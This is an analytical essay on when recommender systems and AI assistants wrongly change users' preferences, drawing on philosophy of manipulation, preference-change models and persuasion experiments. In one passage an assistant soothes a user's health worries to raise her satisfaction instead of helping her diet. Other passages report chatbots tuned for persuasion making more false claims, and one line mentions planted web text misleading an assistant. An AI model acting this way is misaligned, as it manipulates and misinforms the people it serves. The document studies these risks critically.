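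Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends openly parade martinis in front of this person, and the person gives in, the decision is bad but still the person's own. Suppose instead that friends secretly arrange for the person to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person stays sober. Susser and colleagues count only the secret plan as manipulation, even though the person agrees with its goal. By the same reasoning, the staff at Chloe's app manipulated her.

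Nobody knows everything that affects their choices, so the definition needs a limit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. An influence is hidden when reasonable guesses about its purpose or workings would be wrong. Ana probably assumes that her app plays songs it predicts she will keep listening to, and she is right. Ben may assume that he sees betting tips because he likes football, but he sees them because his team has just lost. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues add that online manipulation works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions, which also fits Ben's case better than Ana's.

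Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is done openly. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. In another, an office worker openly plies a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, with drink to beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues answer that such pressure is coercion if the target couldn't resist it, and that otherwise she simply acted on bad reasons. This preserves the definition but gives platforms an easy excuse. Ben's app could display a notice saying that it shows him betting tips after defeats because he is most likely to watch them then. Although the influence would no longer be hidden, Ben would be little better off.

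### Bad reasons and indifference to reasons

The philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation doesn't depend on secrecy. As Susser and colleagues describe it, beliefs should ideally be true, desires should be for things a person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating people means pushing one of these away from the ideal, for example by lying to them, tempting them or provoking them. On this account, Daniel has been manipulated, because exaggerated posts have made him angrier than the facts justify, and Ben has been manipulated into wanting to bet. Ana has not been manipulated, because jazz is worth wanting, and neither has Chloe, because the films she saw are accurate.

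The difficulty is deciding who sets the ideals. Noggle goes by the manipulator's own view of them, so a campaigner who sincerely thinks that bad driving deserves fury doesn't manipulate Daniel by making him angrier about it. Ranking software has no view on how angry Daniel ought to be, so on a strict reading it can't manipulate anyone. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, uses ideals that are objectively in the target's interest. Under her definition the software can manipulate Daniel, but somebody has to decide how much anger about drivers is good for him, and few people would want a platform to make that decision about their politics.

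Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, looks instead at why someone chose a particular method of influence. On this account, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method wasn't chosen in order to show people reasons. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes, and would switch to lies if they worked better, is therefore manipulative. Klenk applies the account to YouTube's "watch next" system, which picks videos to achieve an effect, whether or not they give the viewer any reason to watch. He used to call such influence "careless", but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators take great care.

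This account suits software because it depends on what a system is for, so nobody has to prove what its designers privately intended. It also applies to all three feeds that rank by engagement, including Ana's, but not to the staff at Chloe's app, who chose films for what the films explain.

It is hard to accept that Ana's app wronged her in the way that Ben's wronged him. A busker who plays whatever earns the most money is in the same position as Ana's app, and Klenk acknowledges the risk that his account covers too many cases. Listeners discover reasons to like a record by hearing it, but on Klenk's account this doesn't clear the app, because it would have played an advertising jingle if that had kept her listening longer. His test is more useful as a warning about a company's methods than as a judgment of each result. A company that doesn't care whether people have good reasons to watch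 can produce both Ana's case and Ben's with the same software, and it will count both as successes.

### Wanting to want something

Another approach is to ask how people regard their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as Ben's urge to bet, from second-order desires, which are about what to want. Ben resembles Frankfurt's "unwilling addict", who has a craving and wishes it didn't move him. In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown argues that feeds ranked by clicks and viewing time create this kind of conflict by design, because those signals reveal little about second-order desires.

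Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin use the broader term "meta-preferences" in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Some meta-preferences are about a preference the person has now, such as a guilty pleasure, which they like but wish they didn't. Others are about future preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and might welcome learning to like mushrooms on a cookery course but resent an advertiser's tricks. Chloe has acquired a desire she hoped for, but she may still object to how the staff gave it to her.

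Second-order desires aren't always wiser or more genuine than first-order ones. A man brought up to be ashamed of his attraction to men may wish he didn't feel it, and a feed that served that wish would be bad for him. Brown describes the opposite experience of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She hadn't asked for either, and a feed based only on her requests might never have prompted the thought.

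A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim. The system shows her many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of where she lives. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim, and distances herself from her relatives. She would have been better off with a truthful explanation of why she was seeing the posts.

This table applies each account to the four cases. For Noggle's account, it uses Barnhill's version.

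| Account | Jazz | Outrage | Gambling | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Influence away from ideals | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Indifference to reasons | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Second-order desires | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Meta-preferences | Acceptable if Ana likes finding new music | Wrong by January's, acceptable by June's | Wrong | Welcome result, doubtful method |

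The accounts agree only about gambling, so a regulator who wants a rule that people with different philosophies can support might start there. Second-order desires give no ground for objecting to Daniel's anger, because they changed along with it. He didn't want to be angry when he was calm, but he approves of his anger now, so he is never at odds with himself.

### Judging by the earlier or the later self

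If Daniel's present approval is enough to make a change acceptable, a platform can excuse any change by making it thorough enough that he approves of it. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, show why it doesn't help to require that he also endorse his reasons for approving. If Daniel endorses his anger, we can ask how he came to endorse it, then how he came to accept his grounds for doing so, and so on without end. He could have been manipulated at any stage. They conclude that a person can meet the usual philosophical conditions for autonomy, such as reflecting on their reasons and endorsing them, and still be manipulated.

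Letting a person's earlier self veto changes of preference is no better. A ten-year-old who would rather play football than read can't yet appreciate what reading will come to mean to them, and most education would fail a test that required the student's approval beforehand.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually scores every outcome with one fixed function. In this model, the score depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Their main example is an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first theory scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him three theories scores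 +100 in total, so a system that scores each theory by the preferences he has when he sees it will convert him.

Judging by Bob's original preferences would protect him only if he began as a sceptic. If he began as a believer, the system should keep showing him conspiracy theories, and should persuade him again if he stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, where each step would score −10 by his new preferences.

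The paper compares eight standards.

| Standard | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores any objection from before the change |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock people in, or make them miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving preferences beyond that path, and can still encourage harmful influence |
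| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

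The last standard allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Carroll and colleagues devised it so that no "self" would be worse off. It would rule out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but also many lessons.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a less demanding approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that people facing such a choice should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. The invented figures below give the value of each change compared with leaving the feed as it was.

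| Change | By earlier preferences | By later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz | −1 | 8 |
| Outrage | −6 | 8 |
| Gambling | −5 | −7 |
| Smoking | 5 | 7 |

If w is the weight on the earlier self, jazz is worth −w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 9w, and outrage is worth 8 − 14w. Any weight between about 0.57 and 0.89 therefore allows the jazz and forbids the outrage, as most people would probably want.

This works only because Ana's dislike of jazz was mild. Suppose a teenager who hates opera (−6) is taken to one on a compulsory school trip and ends up loving it (8). The scores for outrage are the same, so no weight can allow one change and forbid the other. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that the influence on Bob can look desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. The difference between opera and outrage must therefore lie in something the scores leave out, such as whether the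 teenager learned something true or could have walked away afterwards.

A person may also be unable to judge a change in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. She argues that people therefore can't decide whether to have such an experience in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and comparing them. Learning to love jazz is a small example, since Ana couldn't hear in January what she hears in it now.

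Brown cites a partial answer from Pettigrew, which is to find out how similar people fared. Someone unsure about having children can ask parents with similar lives and personalities how they have found it. A platform has unusually good data for this and could tell Ana how many listeners like her were glad to have discovered jazz. But those listeners would be answering after their preferences had changed, and Daniel would also say he was glad. The answers are more informative if they come from people who have since moved to a different feed, or if they cover things that matter to people both before and after the change, such as sleep, money and friendships.

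### Preferences that fit a narrow life

The earlier self may also be a poor judge because its preferences grew out of unfair conditions. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" if it comes from learning to want only what seems available, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how inequality shapes what people want from work and care, and how readily they speak up for themselves. If a girl's feed never shows her a female engineer, she may lose interest in engineering, and the feed may then correctly predict that she won't click on videos about it.

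A recommender can also create adaptive preferences by lowering what people hope for. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, which is easier to do by soothing her worries about her health than by changing her diet. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied.

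Some adaptation is sensible, as when a runner with a ruined knee comes to love swimming. It would be cruel to keep judging that runner's life by marathons. One way to tell sensible adaptation from a loss is to ask whether the person would keep the preference if the missing option came back. The girl might take up engineering if she saw how she could do it, and Alice might return to her diet if it became easier. The test requires actually offering the option as well as asking about it, because people may not be able to picture an option they have never had.

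### Staying near a neutral baseline

The most cautious rule for a platform is never to sway preferences. The rule needs a baseline for comparison, just as measuring a shift does. Kanwal and Tran propose a looser version that permits some movement. At each step t, the gap Δ(t) is the distance between a person's expected preferences under the ranking and under the baseline. The platform must keep within two limits:

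Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B over the whole period

Here δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time, and B is the budget for the sum of the gaps. Suppose Daniel would click on 4% of angry posts under the baseline, and the new ranking raises this to 5%, 6%, 7% and then 8% over four months. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, which add up to 10. A budget of 8 would therefore stop the ranking in the fourth month.

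The baseline may itself be bad. If Ben would keep betting without the app, a rule that keeps him near the baseline also keeps him near his habit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where a person's existing path includes addiction or discrimination. The rule could also block the films that helped Chloe. A defender can reply that a platform often can't tell good changes from bad ones, so limiting both gives people time to notice what is happening to them. Designers can also choose a baseline that suits the setting. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the comparison.

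That is a good argument for slowing a system down, but the budget can run out even after a user's tastes have stopped changing. If Ana's love of jazz keeps her a steady two points from her baseline, the gaps add up to 10 by the fifth month and break the same limit, even though she is happy with her tastes. A platform would do better to treat a breach as a reason to investigate than as proof of wrongdoing.

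### Asking for consent

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change someone's preferences should ask that person before recommending it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content before they watch. Under this rule, Ana's app could ask whether she would like to explore jazz, and Chloe's could ask whether she wanted help wanting to quit, while Daniel would have refused if asked in January.

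The platform would first need a reliable forecast of preference shifts, which existing methods can't provide for real users. It would also have to ask about a great many items, and Brown cites research showing that many users see little value in the controls they already have. A platform could instead ask occasionally about broad kinds of change, such as new music or stronger political feelings, and treat silence as a refusal for the riskiest kinds.

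A platform can also influence the meta-preferences on which consent depends. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change these first and then change the person's other preferences with permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since seeing a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they leave open how easily a recommender could shift meta-preferences. As a precaution, the platform could keep the answer Daniel gave in January and show it to him before accepting a different one in June.

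Requiring consent can also prevent discovery. Ellie House, for example, probably would not have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests that a platform could describe the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more of it. That might have worked for House, but some people would be alarmed to learn what a company had inferred about them, and a wrong inference could mislead someone as Farah's feed misled her.

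### Allowing changes that benefit the user

Another rule would let a platform change preferences whenever the user benefits. Under this rule, Ana's jazz and Chloe's films are acceptable and Ben's betting tips are not. Public health campaigns have long worked this way. Kanwal and Tran note that health services treat preferences for smoking and other drugs as legitimate targets for intervention, because addiction and misinformation helped form them.

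The rule gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as a benefit. A company that earns money from viewing time is a poor judge of whether more viewing is good for people, and even an honest company may confuse its staff's tastes with its users' interests. A good result also doesn't show that the method was fair, as in the case of the secret articles about calories. Someone who learned of that plan could be glad to have stayed sober and still be angry with the friends.

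Supporters can narrow the rule to benefits that both the earlier and the later self accept. Chloe's films pass because, before she saw them, she already wished she wanted to quit. The narrower rule is close to unambiguous desirability and has the same drawback: Ana's new taste for jazz fails if she disliked jazz even slightly at first. The rule works better as a condition for deliberate campaigns than as a test for every song in a playlist.

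### Openness and the chance to object

A platform could set standards for how it changes people's preferences instead of judging the preferences they end up with. Kanwal and Tran say that the mechanisms of preference change should be "visible, governable, and open to normative scrutiny". The gap limits are one of their five constraints. Under the other four, a system should not set people's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments, people should endorse what happened when they look back on it, the system should not add to the factual errors their preferences depend on, and it should keep their options open when it is unclear what they want.

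These constraints rule out Ben's feed, which pits his urge to bet against his wish to stop, and Daniel's, which relies on exaggeration. Ana's app passes if she can easily turn the jazz off. Chloe's would pass if the staff announced what they were doing. The constraint on factual errors also helps with the teenager and the opera, because it covers something that a weighted average of scores leaves out. The requirement to endorse the result in retrospect is weaker, since it relies on the later self's approval, which the system may have produced.

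Contestability goes further than openness. Users could find out that the ranking was pushing them in some direction, object, and have the push removed, and outsiders could challenge a pattern that affected many people. Mondragón Briseño (2024) simulated book recommendations in *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* and found that secretly promoting some books shifted readers' preferences by 9.8%, compared with 4.0% when they knew about the promotion and 2.6% without any promotion. Knowing therefore reduced the influence on the simulated readers but didn't eliminate it, though real readers may behave differently.

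Openness protects people only if they can act on what they learn. The recovering alcoholic knew exactly what her colleague was doing, and Ben may read a notice about betting tips, agree with all of it and still watch the tips. Defenders of a process rule can answer that contestability requires a remedy that works, so Ben should be able to block betting content when he is calm and find it still blocked after a defeat. But his weakness is serious and well documented, so it would be safer to forbid the platform from exploiting it at all, whatever the platform discloses.

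A process rule can't guarantee the best outcome, because people will disagree about which preferences are best. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive standard exists, but point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without one. For example, a good teacher can know that it would be wrong to frighten a pupil into loving opera without having a theory of changing selves.

### Whether personalisation, scale or age matters

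Personalisation makes it possible to exploit a person's weakness when it is greatest. A feed of betting tips shown to everyone may harm more people than Ben's, but it can't be timed for the evening his team loses. Brown mentions a leaked Facebook strategy document describing how the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Using such knowledge to sell them something is worse than showing everyone the same advertisement, because the seller has sought out the people least able to refuse.

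Personalisation is also the only way to respect different readers' conflicting meta-preferences. A front page that is the same for everyone can't both help one reader to like jazz and leave another's tastes alone. Its editor can still check whether the page exaggerates, hides its purpose or feeds a compulsion, since those tests don't depend on who is reading.

Scale matters even when the effect on each person is small. If a ranking change gives one user in 10,000 a gambling problem, a website with 200 members will probably never see a case, while a platform with 100 million users will cause 10,000. The larger company therefore has a stronger duty to look for the harm before and after launch. Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that demands on a system should increase with its influence, so a persistent, personalised system needs stronger safeguards than one with a slight, passing effect.

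Whether a change of preference is wrong depends partly on the user's age. Adults are supposed to shape children's preferences, so a rule that keeps a child's preferences near a baseline, or lets a nine-year-old veto all future interests, makes little sense. But a child's consent counts for less, and Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' approval. Exploiting either sensitivity is therefore harder to excuse when the user is fourteen than when the user is forty. Schools are allowed to change what children want partly because parents, inspectors and other teachers can see the lessons and object to them. A platform should have to accept similar supervision in return for similar freedom to change a fourteen-year-old's tastes.

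## Judging a platform that sets out to persuade

Schools change what children want under the supervision of parents and inspectors. Advertisers, political parties and health ministries try to change what adults want, usually with less supervision, and they pay platforms to help. No experiment is needed to show that these sponsors intend to change minds, but it still matters who chose the goal, whether users know about it, and whether they could accept the reasons for the message if they heard them in full.

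| Persuader | Who chose the goal | Does the user know? | Could the user accept the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shoe company advertising trainers | The company | Yes, if the advertisement has a clear label | Often, if it relies on price or comfort |
| A party seeking votes | The party and its donors | Usually, though not why the party selected them | Yes, if the party would give everyone the same reasons |
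| A health ministry promoting vaccination | The ministry | Usually | Usually, since most people want to avoid illness |
| A platform promoting its own interests | The platform's owner | Often not | Seldom, because nobody presents them |

Suppose a party tells only pensioners that it will raise pensions and only young workers that it will cut taxes, when it can't afford both. Each group might welcome the promise it hears, but neither would accept the party's reason for hiding the other one. A health ministry's goal of getting people to drink less is easier to defend, though people can reasonably reject it. For example, a man of 85 may value his evening whisky more than a few extra months of life.

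A platform that promotes itself is the hardest to judge, because the sponsor also controls the ranking. Suppose a platform opposes a new privacy law and quietly moves posts attacking the law up the feed. Nobody pays for the placement, so there is no advertisement to label, and the feed looks ordinary to users.

### How far a conversation can move political opinions

Experiments with chatbots provide some of the most detailed measurements of deliberate persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

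On average, a conversation lasted about nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. A 200-word message, which is closer to what someone might read in a feed, moved people about 7 points when GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 wrote it. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

This table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added.

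| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking replies by predicted persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking replies by predicted persuasion, leading companies' models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

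The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the 3.50 points to OpenAI's further training. The figure for computing power is less certain for commercial models. Among those, they found no reliable link between size and persuasion, perhaps because each company trains its models differently.

The researchers made chatbots more persuasive with a method that resembles ranking a feed. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A sponsor therefore doesn't need a very large model to persuade people effectively.

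Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

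The false claims themselves may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes very many claims gets more of them wrong. If so, an honest sponsor might lose very little persuasive power under a rule against false claims.

These figures probably overstate what a campaign could achieve with the same models. The researchers paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot. However, the newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and later ones may be more persuasive.

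### Why other studies found more from personalisation

An effect of 0.43 points is surprisingly small given how much advertisers and campaigns care about tailoring messages. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the common theme of research on the subject is that individualised messages work better than generic ones.

Two widely discussed studies point that way. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals tailored to particular personalities or moral outlooks, and tested them on 1,788 people. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age,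 ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

| Study | Task | Message tailored to | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Discuss a political issue | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with personal details | The same approach without that information | 0.43 points more persuasion |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate a social or political issue | Six personal facts | A human opponent without those facts | 81% higher odds of greater agreement |
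| Matz and colleagues, most tests | Rate an advertisement or appeal | One personality trait or moral value | Messages written for other kinds of people | Higher ratings for many, but not all, matched messages |
| Matz and colleagues, final study | Say what a product is worth | The person's most distinctive trait | A generic advertisement | $117 more for a weekend in Rome, no clear gain for trainers |

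The comparison group explains much of the difference. The 81% in the debate study combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal information. It means that the informed GPT-4 beat the human 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The odds were 48.7% higher with it, equivalent to winning about 60% of the time, with a margin of error from 49% to 69%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The study leaves open whether personalisation helped.

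Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared messages written for different kinds of people. An advertisement written for introverts may put extraverts off, so a matching message can do much better than a mismatched one even if it is no better than an ordinary advertisement. Only their last study used generic advertisements. It asked people how much they would pay for a trip to Rome, on a scale up to $2,000, but nobody bought a trip. People who saw the personalised advertisement first said they would pay $117 more than people who saw the generic one first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements, the gap was $58.

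How much it helps to tailor a message also depends on its subject. An advertisement for a weekend in Rome can offer museums to one person and nightclubs to another, but it is harder to present a tax policy in a way that suits each personality. People may also like the style of a message without changing their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a study of real political advertisements from Facebook, found that people rated advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their openness to new experiences, but it measured those ratings rather than changes in opinion.

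The kind of information used to personalise messages explains less. Jake Teeny, one of Matz's co-authors, told Kellogg Insight that psychological details should work better than demographic ones, which may be too broad. But some of the models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues were given people's own explanations of their political views, and every method of personalisation added less than one point.

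Tests on real customers have produced bigger numbers. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), an earlier study that Matz co-wrote, describes experiments that reached over 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to personality led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. If 20 of every 100,000 viewers normally buy the product, a 50% increase means ten more buyers per 100,000. That may be worth a lot to a company, but it changes very few people's behaviour.

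Such tests are also hard to interpret. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that advertising platforms use an advertisement's content to decide who sees it. Two advertisements may therefore reach different kinds of people, and one may do better because of its audience rather than its wording.

On this evidence, a sponsor persuades people mostly through a good common message, and tailoring adds an uncertain and usually modest amount. Objections to personalised persuasion are stronger when they concern what outsiders can't see and whom the sponsor targets, because these objections don't depend on large average effects.

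### Persuasion by ordering alone

A platform can also persuade people by reordering what others have written. The best-known experiments come from the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson. Their 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reports that biased search rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by "20% or more". Epstein (2023) included it in testimony to the US Senate.

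In the first four experiments, Americans used an imitation search engine to learn about two candidates in a past Australian election. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but one group saw those favouring Julia Gillard first, another saw those favouring Tony Abbott first, and a third saw a balanced mixture. After participants had read the pages, the number choosing the candidate their list favoured rose by between 37% and 63%. They knew almost nothing about either candidate beforehand, so any information was likely to affect them.

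The fifth experiment was more realistic. It recruited 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, most of whom knew the three main candidates well. Support for the favoured candidates rose by 10.6%. The 20% figure excludes 56 people who moved away from the candidate their list favoured, on the theory that a search engine would learn not to show such people biased results.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that the 10.6% figure greatly exaggerates the effect because it combines the gains of rival candidates. Across the three groups, 728 people supported the favoured candidate before searching and 805 afterwards. The extra 77 are 10.6% of the original supporters but only 3.6% of all participants. The gain for each candidate was between 2% and 4% of the group.

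The order does seem to have caused the change. Support for Rahul Gandhi rose by 29 people in the group shown results favouring him, rose by one in the group shown results favouring Arvind Kejriwal, and fell by ten in the group shown results favouring Narendra Modi. A gain of 4% can matter in a close election. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and 4% of the undecided voters move to one candidate, that candidate gains about 0.3% of the vote. The Australian election used in the experiments had a margin of 0.24%. But the 0.3% gain depends on all the undecided voters seeing the biased results and on the effect lasting until they vote. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might fade within hours.

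Few participants complained about the rankings. In India, 99.5% showed no sign of noticing the bias. The researchers probably missed some people who had noticed, because they asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them. In the large American experiment, the 120 people who noticed the bias changed their views at least as much as the rest.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design with 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on the topic they searched for. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. For artificial intelligence, the increase was 31 people out of 246. The study supports the original finding, but it isn't independent, because Epstein ran both studies, and it uses the same kind of measure.

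*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes a separate test in which researchers randomly gave people search results in either a very biased or a nearly unbiased order. The bias significantly predicted changes of opinion only when people clicked on at least one result, which suggests order persuades mainly by affecting what people read. People can often read a post in a feed without clicking on it, so a biased order might influence them more easily there. However, they are also less likely to be looking for an answer than people using a search engine.

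### From a labelled advertisement to an altered preference

Sponsors now pay to appear beside answers written by AI, and AI can combine a persuasive message with control over what people see next. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) divides commercial influence into four levels. Suppose Daniel asks an AI assistant for a faster way to get to work.

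| Level | What a sponsor could pay for | How an auditor could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Product mention | An advertisement for one electric bike | Look for the product in the answer |
| Slanted information | An answer that dwells on the cost of driving and leaves out the bus | Compare it with the answer Daniel would have got without the payment |
| Steered behaviour | A button that books a test ride at one shop | Estimate what he would have done without the button |
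| Altered preferences | Months of answers that teach him to care more about speed than cost | Follow him and similar people over a long period |

At every level, Qiu and Mei define influence as the difference a sponsor makes:

Influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it)

P is a probability. If the assistant would recommend the bike in 10% of such conversations without payment and does so in 25% with payment, the influence is 15 percentage points. A company could measure this by running the same questions through its system with and without the sponsor. Outsiders usually can't run the version without the sponsor.

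The evidence is best for product mentions. As of May 2026, the main advertising systems visibly separated advertisements from answers. ChatGPT, for example, showed some users labelled advertisements below its answers. Qiu and Mei cite one study in which researchers put advertisements in the answers themselves and 49% of users failed to detect them. They cite another in which persuasion by a language model nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored products.

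Slanted information also persuades people in experiments. In one that Qiu and Mei describe, articles written by a language model shifted people's views on policy through selective emphasis, although the facts were accurate. This is a serious problem for the view that honest persuasion only requires true statements. However, these experiments don't show that any assistant is selling slanted information.

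There is less evidence about steered behaviour. AI agents that shop for people tend to choose products less often when they are labelled "Sponsored" and more often when the platform endorses them, so a platform could steer purchases more effectively by recommending its own products than by selling advertisements. The search company Perplexity offered sponsored follow-up questions, which could lead users towards an advertiser's topic, but reportedly phased them out.

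Direct evidence is scarcest for changes in what people want. Qiu and Mei found little on whether any deployed commercial system has caused such changes over the long term. They cite studies in which chatbots changed beliefs and writing assistants shifted opinions, but a change of opinion isn't necessarily a change in what someone wants. The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured only opinions.

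The right remedy also depends on who is behind the influence. If an advertiser pays for it, the remedy is disclosure. If the platform favours its own products, competition law may be more useful. If an outsider plants misleading text in web pages that the assistant reads, the platform has a security problem.

### A checklist for persuasion objectives

A platform or regulator can ask five questions about any persuasion objective. Are the claims true, and do they leave an accurate impression? Does the user know that the message is meant to persuade, and why they are seeing it? Is the sponsor named? Can the user easily refuse this message and others like it? Does the message avoid exploiting a weakness that the sponsor or platform knows about?

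The other conditions matter because disclosure alone offers limited protection. When Matz and colleagues told people that an AI had written advertisements for particular personalities, the advantage of messages that matched the reader's personality didn't change significantly. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result.

In the first of two invented examples, a platform shows every adult the same notice from the health ministry in October. It says that pharmacies are offering free flu vaccinations, gives the expected benefit and the common side effects, and links to the evidence. A button hides the notice and any later reminders. In the second example, a bookmaker pays to reach viewers of betting tips when their team has just lost. Ten minutes after a defeat, Ben gets a free bet with the words "Win it back tonight".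 The promotion carries the bookmaker's name and a small "Sponsored" label.

| Condition | Vaccination notice | Gambling promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Passes if the figures are right and the risks are included | Fails, because it suggests that another bet is a good way to recover losses |
| Disclosure | Passes, because its purpose is plain and everyone gets it | Fails, because the label doesn't explain the timing |
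| Known sponsor | Passes | Passes |
| Easy refusal | Passes | Fails if Ben can hide one promotion but can't block them all |
| No use of a known weakness | Passes | Fails, because the bookmaker chose the moment when he finds it hardest to stop |

Someone who hides the notice can still get vaccinated, so the hide button should stay, even though a health official might object that flu spreads and one person's refusal can affect others. A ministry that wants to require vaccination should argue for that openly instead of relying on a notice that nobody can dismiss. The notice would fail on truth if it exaggerated the danger of flu, even if it persuaded many people to get vaccinated.

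Even if the bookmaker corrected the wording, explained why Ben was getting the offer and added a button to block all gambling promotions, the offer would be unacceptable because it would still arrive when he is least able to refuse it. Sending the same offer to every adult at noon on a Tuesday would remove the targeting, but the platform would still need to exclude anyone who had asked not to see such offers.

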